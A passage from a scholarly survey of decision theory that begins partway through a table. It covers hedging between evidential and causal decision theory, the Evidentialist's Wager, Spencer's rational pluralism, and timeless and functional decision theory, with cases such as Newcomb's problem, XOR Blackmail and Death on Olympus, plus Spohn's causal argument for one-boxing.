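| $1 | More than about 0.000001 |
| $1,000 | More than about 0.00102 |
| $500,000 | More than about 0.51 |
| $980,000 | No weight is enough |

A causalist who wants to give EDT some influence may find the second row surprising. With the original prizes, she can still take both boxes only if she gives EDT a weight of about one thousandth or less.

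### Weights as credences

MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, uses the same arithmetic as Nozick but treats the weights as the agent's credences in the two theories. The agent hedges because she does not know which theory is correct, so if she were certain of CDT, she would follow it. Nozick instead holds that both kinds of reasoning have real authority, and his weights measure how much each has.

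MacAskill illustrates the idea with two versions of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the opaque box may contain the means to save a million lives, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. In the second, the transparent box will certainly save a million lives, and the opaque box may save another million and also contain the gum. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box in both cases, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks it is clearly wrong to take both boxes in the first case, where only the gum is at stake according to CDT, and clearly wrong to take only one in the second, where only the gum is at stake according to EDT.

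In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues add cases in which one theory is indifferent. If the transparent box is empty, CDT values both acts equally and EDT favours one-boxing by $980,000, so even an agent with 90 percent credence in CDT has nothing to lose by taking one box. If the transparent box holds $980,000, EDT is indifferent and the same reasoning favours taking both. They also imagine a book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. Refusing to pay $5 for the book seems reckless when lives are at stake, yet the payment is a waste according to both theories, because each already recommends an act.

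In a study by MacAskill and colleagues, people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. But this does not show that they were hedging between the theories. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, suggest that a person may one-box because she doubts the story's causal structure. If she cannot rule out that her choice influences the prediction, she has reason to take one box. She would take both if the opaque box became transparent, because that would remove her doubt.

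Their suggestion leads to the same formula. Let c be the agent's credence that her choice influences the prediction, so that one-boxing would make the million likely and two-boxing would make it unlikely. CDT then favours one-boxing if c(2p − 1)M > L. An ordinary causalist whose credence in such influence is slightly more than one in a thousand would therefore behave like someone who gives EDT that much credence.

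In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) argues that hedging also explains the common judgements that it is rational to smoke in the smoking lesion case and irrational to press the psychopath button. If so, the judgement about the button is weaker evidence against CDT, because someone who mostly believes CDT might not press it as a hedge.

How well hedging works depends on the payoffs. With those used earlier, an agent should smoke only if her credence in EDT is below 1/18. If she thinks it 5 percent likely that she is a psychopath, she should leave the button alone only if her credence in EDT is above 1/19. Hedging therefore supports both judgements only in the narrow range between 1/19 and 1/18. Other payoffs would widen this range, but then hedging explains both judgements only if people imagine different stakes in the two stories.

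### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is far more likely to be true. Suppose the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses if a 99 percent reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is 9.9 lives and that of two-boxing is 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by one life. In this case, an agent with 1 percent credence in EDT should still take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is much less than 0.99 × 1.

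The calculation changes if many other people, perhaps in the distant future, face similar choices and reason as she does. Her one-boxing is then evidence that they will one-box too and save more lives. It does not cause them to one-box, so the difference for CDT is still one life. If her choice raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by only one percentage point, each person adds 0.088 lives to the difference for EDT, and about 1,025 people are enough to outweigh her 99 percent credence in CDT. MacAskill and colleagues think the real number could easily be larger, citing an estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

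Some people might tend to do the opposite of what she does. If they exactly balanced the people who resemble her, EDT would be indifferent and CDT would determine her choice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that such a balance would be a remarkable coincidence. If people who tend to do the opposite outnumbered those who resemble her, EDT itself would recommend taking both boxes, and its stakes would still determine what she should do.

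The argument also requires a common scale for the two theories. Finding one is very difficult in ethics, because there is no obvious way to determine how many deaths in a consequentialist theory are as bad as breaking a moral rule in a deontological one. MacAskill and colleagues think it is easier in decision theory. EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, but neither tells the agent what to value, so both can use her own values for the outcomes. If she is an altruist, her moral view supplies these values. If they have to be inferred from her preferences, a theorem by James Joyce that covers both theories makes it possible to use the same values in each.

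One objection is that this scale is biased towards EDT. Comparing total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism raises a similar problem. If a benefit counts equally for both theories in a world with one person, it counts a billion times more for the total view in a world with a billion, so the total view always outweighs the average view. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case where the shared scale lowers EDT's stakes. An agent can win money for charity in a Newcomb problem with $10,000 in the transparent box and either $20,000 or nothing in the opaque one. Her evil twin, who always chooses as she does, faces the same problem with half the sums and gives his winnings to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as her charity does good. On CDT, taking both boxes is better by $10,000, with or without the twin. On EDT, taking only the opaque box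 is better by $9,600 without the twin and by $4,800 with him.

This shows that EDT's advantage comes from beliefs about the world, not from the scale itself. It does not fully answer a causalist, who can agree about how good each outcome is and still ask why losing one expected life by EDT's calculation, if EDT is true, is as serious a mistake as losing one by CDT's calculation, if CDT is true.

If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of the agent, the exact scale matters less. Infinitely many lives are saved whatever she does, but we can compare the expected results of her options within larger and larger regions around her. As the regions grow, the difference between her options grows without limit under EDT but stays the same under CDT, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough for its recommendation to prevail. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this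 method has a serious drawback, since it can rank one world above another even when both contain the same people with the same welfare, just in different places.

Another difficulty is that an agent can doubt the advice to hedge. She might give some credence to *My Favourite Theory*, the view that she should follow whichever decision theory she finds most plausible. She then needs a further theory for choosing between hedging and not hedging, and she can be uncertain about that theory too. Philip Trammell argued in 2019 that under some conditions the evaluations at successive levels converge, which would end the regress. MacAskill and colleagues call the problem a major challenge and assume that it has some solution. They therefore conclude only that if an altruist should hedge, she should usually do what EDT recommends.

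### Different standards for different decisions

A weighted combination uses one formula for every decision. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, gives an argument that counts against any formula of this kind. In his version of the two-handed pointing case, the predictor has again put $100 in the box he thought the agent would not choose. She gets $5 extra if she uses her right hand, but he is right 90 percent of the time about people who use their right hand and only 50 percent of the time about people who use their left. If she thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, the values are:

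| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Either box, left hand | $50 | $50 |
| Either box, right hand | $15 | $55 |

Spencer judges that the agent should use her left hand. A weighted sum also recommends this if the weight on EDT is above 1/8. Now suppose she cannot point to the black box but everything else stays the same. Using her right hand is then $5 better than her only alternative in every state, so this is a Newcomb problem, and Spencer thinks she should use her right hand. But the values for the white box have not changed, so a weighted sum with a weight above 1/8 on EDT still recommends her left.

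The same reasoning applies to any theory that gives each option a score unaffected by the other options. It will not persuade committed evidentialists, who reject the second judgement, or committed causalists, who reject the first. The argument does not apply to theories whose scores depend on the other options, such as Wedgwood's, but Spencer doubts that anyone can explain why maximising such a complicated quantity should make an act rational.

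He proposes *rational pluralism*, on which different quantities make options rational in different decisions. The agent should use the best quantity that can guide her. An option *stably maximises* a quantity if it scores highest both by her present credences and by those she would have on the supposition that she chooses it. In an unstable decision, no option stably maximises U, the quantity CDT tells her to maximise. She therefore cannot choose an option because it maximises U, since it would no longer do so once she chose it. V, the quantity EDT tells her to maximise, can always guide her because it evaluates each option on the supposition that she chooses it.

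The simplest version uses U when some option stably maximises it and V otherwise. Spencer thinks this fails in a more elaborate pointing case. Two days ago, a very reliable predictor forecast which hand the agent would use. If he predicted her right hand, he assigned her an opponent who predicts people's choice of box with 90 percent accuracy. If he predicted her left, he assigned her one whose predictions are no better than a coin toss. Yesterday the opponent put $100 in the box he thought she would not choose. Under EDT, using her left hand is again worth about $50 and using her right about $15, but her choice of hand no longer affects how predictable she is. Against either opponent, she expects $5 more with her right hand, so using her left would only give her good news about which opponent she has.

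Spencer therefore adds quantities between U and V. U holds fixed everything up to the moment of choice that the agent cannot affect. The quantities in between hold fixed only the past up to some earlier time, and V holds nothing fixed. Starting from U, the agent should use the first quantity that some option stably maximises. Here that quantity holds fixed which opponent she has but not what he put in the boxes, and it favours her right hand. But the advice depends on the order of events. If the opponents had made their predictions before the other predictor did, the theory would recommend her left hand. Spencer is unsure whether that is a mistake. If it is, he would order the quantities by how easily the facts they hold fixed could have been different, instead of by time.

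To justify starting with U, Spencer scores each quantity by how much value the agent expects from the option it selects. In a simulation of 15,000 random decisions, the average score fell steadily from 1 for U to about 0.964 for V. But he weights the states by the agent's unconditional credences, as CDT does, so U was certain to come first. An evidentialist would weight them by their probabilities given the act. Spencer replies that he has found no plausible scoring method that ranks V above U without sometimes also ranking V above the option's actual value, even though no guide could be better than actual value.

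According to Gallow, the core of Spencer's theory for two options is that an agent should choose x if U(x) > U(y) and U_x(x) > U_x(y), meaning that x looks better than y now and still looks better on the supposition that she chooses it. If each option looks worse than the other on the supposition that she chooses it, she should, roughly, choose the one with the higher value under EDT.

This rule recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and not pressing the psychopath button. Unlike benchmark theory and graded ratifiability, it still recommends not pressing when a world without psychopaths is worth 100. But it also favours Right over Left in Wedgwood's two-box example, a preference he would call managing the news.

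When both options are ratifiable, the rule's recommendation depends on which one the agent expects to choose. Under this rule, as under CDT, a traveller who is more than 80 percent confident that he will go to Aleppo should look for the fairy godmother's cake there, although his chances would be better in Damascus. Gallow considers this dependence a fault. Spencer accepts it because he thinks an agent may always choose an option if she knows both that she will choose it and that it is better than the others.

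## Timeless and functional decision theory

The theories discussed so far differ in which probabilities they use and what they compare an act with, but in all of them the agent supposes that she does one thing instead of another. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed timeless decision theory (TDT), in which she supposes that her *reasoning* reaches one conclusion instead of another. If a predictor has modelled that reasoning, or a twin shares it, then supposing a different conclusion also means supposing a different forecast by the predictor or a different act by the twin. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor to TDT.

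### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) reprinted a 1983 *Scientific American* column about a game he had set for twenty friends. Each had to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that one choice was paired with the choice of each of the other nineteen players. Two cooperators got $3 each from their pairing and two defectors got $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. A player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the others did. Yet each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and only $19 if everyone defected.

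Of the first seven friends whose answers Hofstadter reports, five defected, and one of the two who cooperated had tossed a coin. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's.

Hofstadter thought that their reasoning was incomplete. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reason alone determines the right choice in the game, everyone who reasons correctly must make the same choice. The only possible outcomes for such players are universal cooperation, which pays each of them $57, and universal defection, which pays each $19, so they cooperate. Hofstadter called people who reason this way *superrational*.

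His argument works only for players who are confident that the others reason as they do, and his friends gave him little reason to be confident of that. It also includes no general rule for an agent who faces a predictor instead of an equal, and Yudkowsky set out to supply one.

### A node for the computation

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) begins with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one at Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose you have inspected both machines completely and know they work. You have not done the multiplication, but you know the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think the two are equally likely. You should still be practically certain that both machines will show the same number.

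An ordinary causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, does not give this result. The calculators may be alike because they came from the same factory, but their shared origin adds no information once you know the full physical state of each machine. The graph therefore treats the two displays as independent and assigns a probability of 0.25 to the Mongolian machine showing 669,186 while the other shows 669,168. Yudkowsky corrects this by adding a node for the output of the computation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The node represents uncertainty about arithmetic, which can remain after someone knows every relevant physical fact. He does not think that an abstract product acts on the machines.

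A decision can also be the output of a computation that runs in more than one place. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy Andy and present the copy with Newcomb's problem. They put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the copy takes only that box. An hour later, Andy himself chooses. In Yudkowsky's graph, a node for the output of Andy's decision computation has arrows to the copy's choice, which determines the contents of the box, and to Andy's own choice.

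A causal decision theorist watching other people play would infer the contents of the box from their choices, but on his own turn he would treat his choice as if it had no such connection to the past. Yudkowsky objects that this means imagining one computation giving different outputs in two places. Under TDT, Andy uses the same graph that a spectator would. He sets the node for his computation to each possible output, works out what would follow, and chooses the output with the best result. One-boxing gets him $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets him $1,000, so he takes one box. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarized the rule by saying that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of her computation everywhere it runs.

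TDT agrees with CDT about cases like the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Although the gene influences which computation a person carries out, the output of that computation doesn't affect who has the gene. Setting the output to "don't chew" therefore leaves the probability of the gene unchanged and makes an abscess more likely, so TDT recommends chewing.

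Yudkowsky postponed a formal statement of the procedure because he expected it to need extra steps related to Jeffrey's ratifiability. A deeper difficulty was that a fixed computation has only one possible output, so all but one of the suppositions Andy considers are logically impossible. The procedure therefore needs logical counterfactuals, and FDT has the same need.

### From TDT to FDT

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, identified logical counterfactuals and the choice of whole policies as the most promising subjects for further work. They were interested in a procedure that designers of artificial systems could approximate. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, recast timeless decision theory as a general theory of rational choice.

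In functional decision theory, an agent's decision is the output of a mathematical function whose inputs are her beliefs and observations. Two physical systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on it, and so does anything else that would change if the function's output changed. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. But if that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe's were green.

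Yudkowsky and Soares also changed how the agent uses her observations. She considers the output her function gives for an observation, rather than simply updating her beliefs. This matters in cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker, where she learns something important before she chooses.

Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) presents FDT as a modification of CDT and defends it mainly with unstable decisions, which they expect to divide philosophers less than Newcomb's problem does. They also stress that a predictor need not run a copy of the agent. Death's appointment book can depend on the agent's decision function even if Death knows nothing about how she thinks.

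The two theories have parallel formulas:

CDT: U(x) = Σₛ P(s | do(act = x)) · u(x, s)

FDT: U_FDT(x) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = x)) · u(x, s)

Here P is the agent's credences, G is her graph, and FDT(P, G) is the output of her decision function on those inputs. The *do* operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. Since nothing the agent does can affect a state of nature, P(s | do(act = x)) equals P(s), and the first formula is the one given earlier for CDT. In the second formula, the probability of a state can change with x, because a state that the act cannot affect may still lie downstream of the decision function.

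In CDT's graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the act and the box's contents together determine her payoff. When she intervenes on the act, she cuts the arrow leading into it, so the prediction doesn't change. In FDT's graph, the decision function replaces the predisposition. She intervenes on that function, which changes both her act and the prediction.

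(FDT(P, G) refers to a graph that itself contains a node for FDT(P, G). Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this circularity is harmless, because the agent can use a label for the output without yet knowing what the output is.)

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with a two-player version of Hofstadter's game. An agent and her psychological twin choose in separate rooms, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does.

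| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. For CDT, the probability that the twin cooperates is the same whatever the agent does, so defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating. If both twins follow CDT, both defect and get $1,000 each.

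An FDT agent asks what would happen if the function that she and her twin both compute had one output or the other. If the output were "cooperate", both would cooperate and she would get $1,000,000. If it were "defect", both would defect and she would get $1,000. She therefore cooperates, as Hofstadter recommended, but her reason does not apply to every clever opponent. She defects against an opponent who follows CDT, because that opponent will defect whatever her function outputs.

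### Newcomb's problem and the eye-colour predictor

With the 99 percent predictor, setting the decision function to one-boxing gives a 0.99 probability that the million is in the box, and setting it to two-boxing gives a probability of 0.01. FDT therefore assigns one-boxing an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing an expected value of $11,000, the same as EDT does.

An FDT agent who follows this calculation will become almost certain that the opaque box is full, but she will still leave the other $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that she evaluates two-boxing by supposing that her function had a different output, in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. She does not believe that her choice has a causal effect on the past.

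They reject the dominance argument for the same reason. They think comparing the two acts while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336. If the agent holds fixed the *relation* between her function and the prediction, switching to two boxes makes her poorer. A causalist instead holds the prediction itself fixed. Each side's notion of dominance depends on its own view of what to hold fixed, so neither side can use dominance as neutral evidence.

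Yudkowsky has a better argument that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion. If a CDT agent could bind herself before the predictor acted, she would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the million to be there. She would see no point in committing not to smoke, because that wouldn't change her genes. The two problems therefore differ even by CDT's standards. A causalist can accept this and still take both boxes, arguing that having had a reason to commit earlier doesn't give her a reason to give up $1,000 now.

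FDT does not recommend one-boxing against every accurate predictor. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who relies only on eye colour. Ninety-nine percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty for anyone with blue eyes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction depends on the agent's eye colour and not on the agent's decision function.

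An evidentialist who knows her eye colour would do the same, since her choice would give her no further evidence. But suppose the agent has never seen her own eyes, half the population is blue-eyed, and 99 percent of the other half takes one box. One-boxing is then strong evidence that her eyes are not blue. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Under FDT, the probability of getting the million is one half either way, so two-boxing is better, at $501,000 compared with $500,000.

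The example also shows that a predictor can have a good record even if its predictions don't depend on the agent's function. Levinstein and Soares are less careful about this when they discuss Death, because they treat its reliability as sufficient for that dependence.

### XOR Blackmail

In XOR Blackmail, FDT and CDT agree against EDT. ("XOR" is the logician's abbreviation for "exactly one of the two".) An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this. What happens to her depends on her response and her house:

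| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Suppose the letter arrives. Given that she pays, her house has no termites, so V(pay) is −$1,000. Given that she refuses, it has termites, so V(refuse) is −$1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

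For FDT, let t be the probability of termites. Nothing about an infestation depends on the output of her decision function, so t is the same for both options:

U_FDT(pay) = −$1,001,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t) = −$1,000,000 × t − $1,000

U_FDT(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × t

Levinstein and Soares calculate that refusing is $1,000 better whatever the probability of termites, t, but their calculation includes a payment even when the agent has termites. With an accurate predictor, someone disposed to pay never gets the letter in that case, so her disposition costs her only $1,000 × (1 − t) on average. If one house in ten has termites, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average and people who would refuse lose $100,000. The correction makes the gap smaller, but FDT still advises refusing.

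CDT also recommends refusing, because paying cannot affect whether the house is infested. The FDT agent also considers that her response affects when the predictor writes to her, though not how often she has termites. If she would pay, she gets letters when her house is sound, and if she would refuse, she gets them when it is infested.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this case to the smoking lesion, which they recommend philosophers abandon because it requires an agent who does not know her own desires. The tickle defence does not help here. An evidentialist with perfect self-knowledge, who already knows she will pay, still thinks that refusing would be terrible news about her house. She can correctly point out that nobody who pays after getting a letter has termites, but this is only because the predictor does not write to people with infested houses who would pay.

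### Death on Olympus

FDT also gives a clear answer in the unstable decisions that are a problem for CDT. In the version of Death in Damascus where fleeing costs $1, Death predicts perfectly, so his destination depends on the traveller's decision function. If its output is "stay", she dies in Damascus and gets 0, and if it is "flee", she dies in Aleppo and gets −1, so she stays. When she can buy a coin that Death cannot predict, buying it is worth 499 under FDT and going straight to either city is worth 0, so she buys it.

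Levinstein and Soares then add a third option, which is to pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. The traveller can still stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free. She values escaping death at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she will get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, so dying there is worth $500 after the cost of the climb. Surviving there is worth −$1.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
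|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, both cities are better than Mount Olympus, so CDT never permits the climb, however long the agent deliberates. She goes to one of the cities, where Death meets her and she gets 0. Under FDT, Death's location changes with the output of her decision function. Each city is therefore worth 0 and Olympus is worth 500, so she climbs. EDT also recommends climbing.

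Most of the other alternatives to CDT agree with it here. Wedgwood excludes dominated options. In the pairwise comparisons that Gallow and Podgorski use, each city beats Olympus by 501, because someone who has settled on the mountain thinks she would do 500 better in a city, while someone who has settled on a city thinks she would do 1 worse on the mountain. The two cities tie, so these theories also recommend going to one of them.

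Levinstein and Soares regard this as a counterexample to CDT that should persuade people who are undecided about Newcomb's problem. But choosing between Olympus and just one of the cities has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Climbing corresponds to taking one box, because it does worse wherever Death is, but people who climb end up better off. A convinced two-boxer can say that the traveller on the mountain gave up immortality, since Death was waiting there and either city would have saved her. With two cities, though, she cannot act on this thought with any confidence, because as soon as she settles on one she expects to die in it.

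### Psychopaths and lesions

FDT's recommendation in the Psychopath Button case depends on what makes someone a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares think the most natural view is that a psychopath is someone who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. What the agent would do depends on her decision function, so the graph has one arrow from the function to her act and another from the function to her being a psychopath. If the function's output were "press", she would be a psychopath and would die. With Wedgwood's utilities, pressing is worth −90 and not pressing 0, so she does not press. She does not need to deliberate until she reaches an equilibrium, and unlike Joyce's agent, she is never permitted to press.

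Whether or not she was born a psychopath, her choice does not *cause* her to be one. But if being a psychopath is a matter of how she would decide, she cannot suppose that she decides differently while holding fixed whether she is one.

If psychopathy is instead a condition that bypasses her reasoning and sometimes takes over her behaviour, the arrow from the function to the condition disappears. In a note, Levinstein and Soares compare this possibility to their treatment of Murder Lesion, in which an agent must decide whether to shoot a despot. A lesion cannot change the output of a mathematical function, so they suppose it affects whether the agent follows that output. In one version, with probability y, which is the same with or without the lesion, a built-in urge determines what she does. Otherwise she does what FDT recommends. Among the people who follow the recommendation, one fifth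 have the lesion, as in the whole population, so shooting is worth +2. Recommending it adds 2 × (1 − y) on average, so FDT recommends shooting.

People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who do not, because the lesion gives some of them an urge to shoot. Levinstein and Soares reply that no recommendation could have helped those people. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent would press the psychopath button if she thought her chance of being a psychopath was below 10 percent. Egan's story does not settle which account of psychopathy is right, so FDT only partly supports the view that pressing is wrong on either account.

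### How FDT differs from EDT

EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with a twin, taking one box and climbing Olympus, but they differ on XOR Blackmail and on the case of the agent who does not know her eye colour. They differ because EDT counts everything the agent's choice would indicate about the world, while FDT changes the output of her decision function and then changes only what depends on that output.

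Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a choice between $1 and $100, where there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent's brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check. Suppose she believes that she practically always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then mean that a ray had probably struck her, so EDT values the $100 at about −$900. She takes the $1, which confirms her belief about herself. EDT gives her no reason to act differently once she has this belief, though an evidentialist might ask how a sensible person would have come to hold it. FDT recommends taking the $100, because changing the output of her function does not make cosmic rays more common.

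The same concern explains why TDT sets the value of a node instead of treating the choice as evidence. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* considers an agent who knows that she picks the most valuable option. If she supposes that she picks an option worth 6 over one worth 7, she could infer that the first option must be worth at least 7. Setting the node for her choice removes the usual explanation of that choice, so she can no longer draw this inference.

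Yudkowsky and Soares report that some functional decision theorists hope to replace FDT's intervention with ordinary conditional probabilities, given that the function has a certain output. This evidential version of FDT would still differ from EDT, because the agent would consider evidence about her function instead of evidence about her act.

### Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing

Wolfgang Spohn reaches FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem using only ordinary causal relations. He had defended two-boxing since 1976 with the usual argument that the predictor rewards irrationality, but came to see this as a self-pitying excuse. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box because their causal graphs are incomplete.

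Spohn adds the missing item, the decision itself, as a node separate from the act of taking a box. The decision is the state of mind that leads to the act, including the agent's beliefs, her desires and the intention they produce. If the predictor bases the forecast on this state, the node has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. Both arrows represent ordinary causes that come before their effects. Deciding on one box causes the agent to take one box and the predictor to fill it, so CDT itself recommends deciding on one box.

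Removing the decision from the graph leaves the act and the prediction correlated, because the decision is their common cause. Spohn represents this correlation with an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow is there only because the decision node was removed, although it looks like causation running backwards in time.

Spohn thinks the argument is clearest in the *toxin puzzle*, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. She will check your intention with a brain scanner, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. You seem unable to form the intention, because by noon you will have no reason to carry it out. Spohn answers that you can decide before midnight, in a way that rules out reconsidering. That decision causes both the scanner's reading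 and the drinking, and the $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

His view also differs from EDT. In the smoking lesion case he advises smoking, as CDT does. If the desire to smoke *itself* caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. A correlation matters to him only if it comes from the agent's own decision. Ellery Eells had drawn a similar graph, but he put the common cause before the decision, where his tickle defence applies and leads to two-boxing.

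Timing is a difficulty for Spohn's account. In the toxin puzzle the scientist asks for an early decision, but people in Newcomb's problem seem to start deciding only when they face the boxes, after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that they may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this when they deliberate, much as someone can believe that there are no wild polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. If an agent makes up her mind only in front of the boxes, her decision cannot have caused the prediction, and Spohn's reasoning gives her no reason to leave the $1,000.

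FDT gives that agent the same advice as everyone else because a function does not exist at a particular time, so the prediction can depend on its output even if the agent has not yet begun to think. FDT also covers the twins, whose decisions do not cause each other. Levinstein and Soares mention Spohn's theory as the one possible exception to their claim that every version of CDT recommends against climbing Olympus. Spohn's theory has an advantage over FDT, because an agent who supposes that she had decided differently is supposing something false but not logically impossible.

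## When a prediction depends on your decision procedure

In Spohn's version of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision to the forecast because the decision causes the forecast. In FDT's graph, the arrow runs from a mathematical function to the forecast. Mathematical functions do not cause anything, so this arrow represents subjunctive dependence, meaning the forecast would be different if the function's output were different. Most of FDT's disagreements with CDT depend on claims about subjunctive dependence. Critics have asked what these claims mean and how anyone could tell which things depend on a function.

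### Supposing something impossible

Like the computations in TDT, a fixed decision function has only one possible output for a given input. An FDT agent whose function outputs one-boxing must therefore suppose something impossible when she evaluates two-boxing. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*, so FDT's logical counterfactuals are counterpossibles whenever they suppose an output that the function does not have.

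On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's standard account of conditionals, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional counts as true whatever B is. So if the function cannot output two-boxing, "if the function output two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty" and "if the function output two-boxing, the opaque box would be full" are both true. An agent who is certain that her function outputs one-boxing would give both conditionals a probability of 1. If she used these probabilities as weights, she would value two-boxing at $1,000 + $1,001,000 = $1,002,000, which is more than anyone can win.

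Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". They would like an operator that revises an agent's credences to represent a scenario where a given logical sentence is true, but they do not know how to define one. Instead, they assume that the agent already has a graph of everything that would change with the function's output, and they apply Pearl's *do* operator to it. This makes the calculation possible, but it requires the answer to the disputed question as an input. Pearl has explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for arrows that start from a function. Yudkowsky and Soares think finding one is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

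Levinstein and Soares admit in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT also lacks a theory of algorithmic similarity. A predictor with a decent but imperfect model of the agent does not compute exactly her function. Levinstein and Soares still want the predictor's output and the agent's to vary together, but they cannot yet say how similar two algorithms must be for this to happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They think this requires the same impossible supposition, although it seems to avoid it because she could have used another function. The predictor forecasts the output of the function she actually uses, which is the one making this comparison. She would therefore have to suppose that the predictor treats her actual function as if it behaved like the one she is considering.

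They are still optimistic, because people seem to reason about impossibilities without much trouble. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. The comparison is imperfect, because a mathematician who has not settled a conjecture treats both answers as open, whereas an FDT agent who has worked out that she will take one box must suppose that her function has an output she knows it lacks.

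### Which function the agent has in mind

According to Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, "my decision algorithm" has an ambiguity similar to that of "the number of planets". The number of planets is eight, and it could have been nine because the solar system could have had another planet, but the number eight itself could not have been nine. Similarly, "my decision algorithm" can mean the particular function that I in fact use (the *de re* reading), which could not have had a different output. It can also mean whatever function I use (the *de dicto* reading), in which case the output could have been different, because I could have used a different function.

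Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading is enough to produce FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. If the agent had used a function that outputs two-boxing, a predictor who studied her would have studied that function and left the box empty. This reading also suits people better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes their own decision-making, and their expected utility calculations should reflect that uncertainty.

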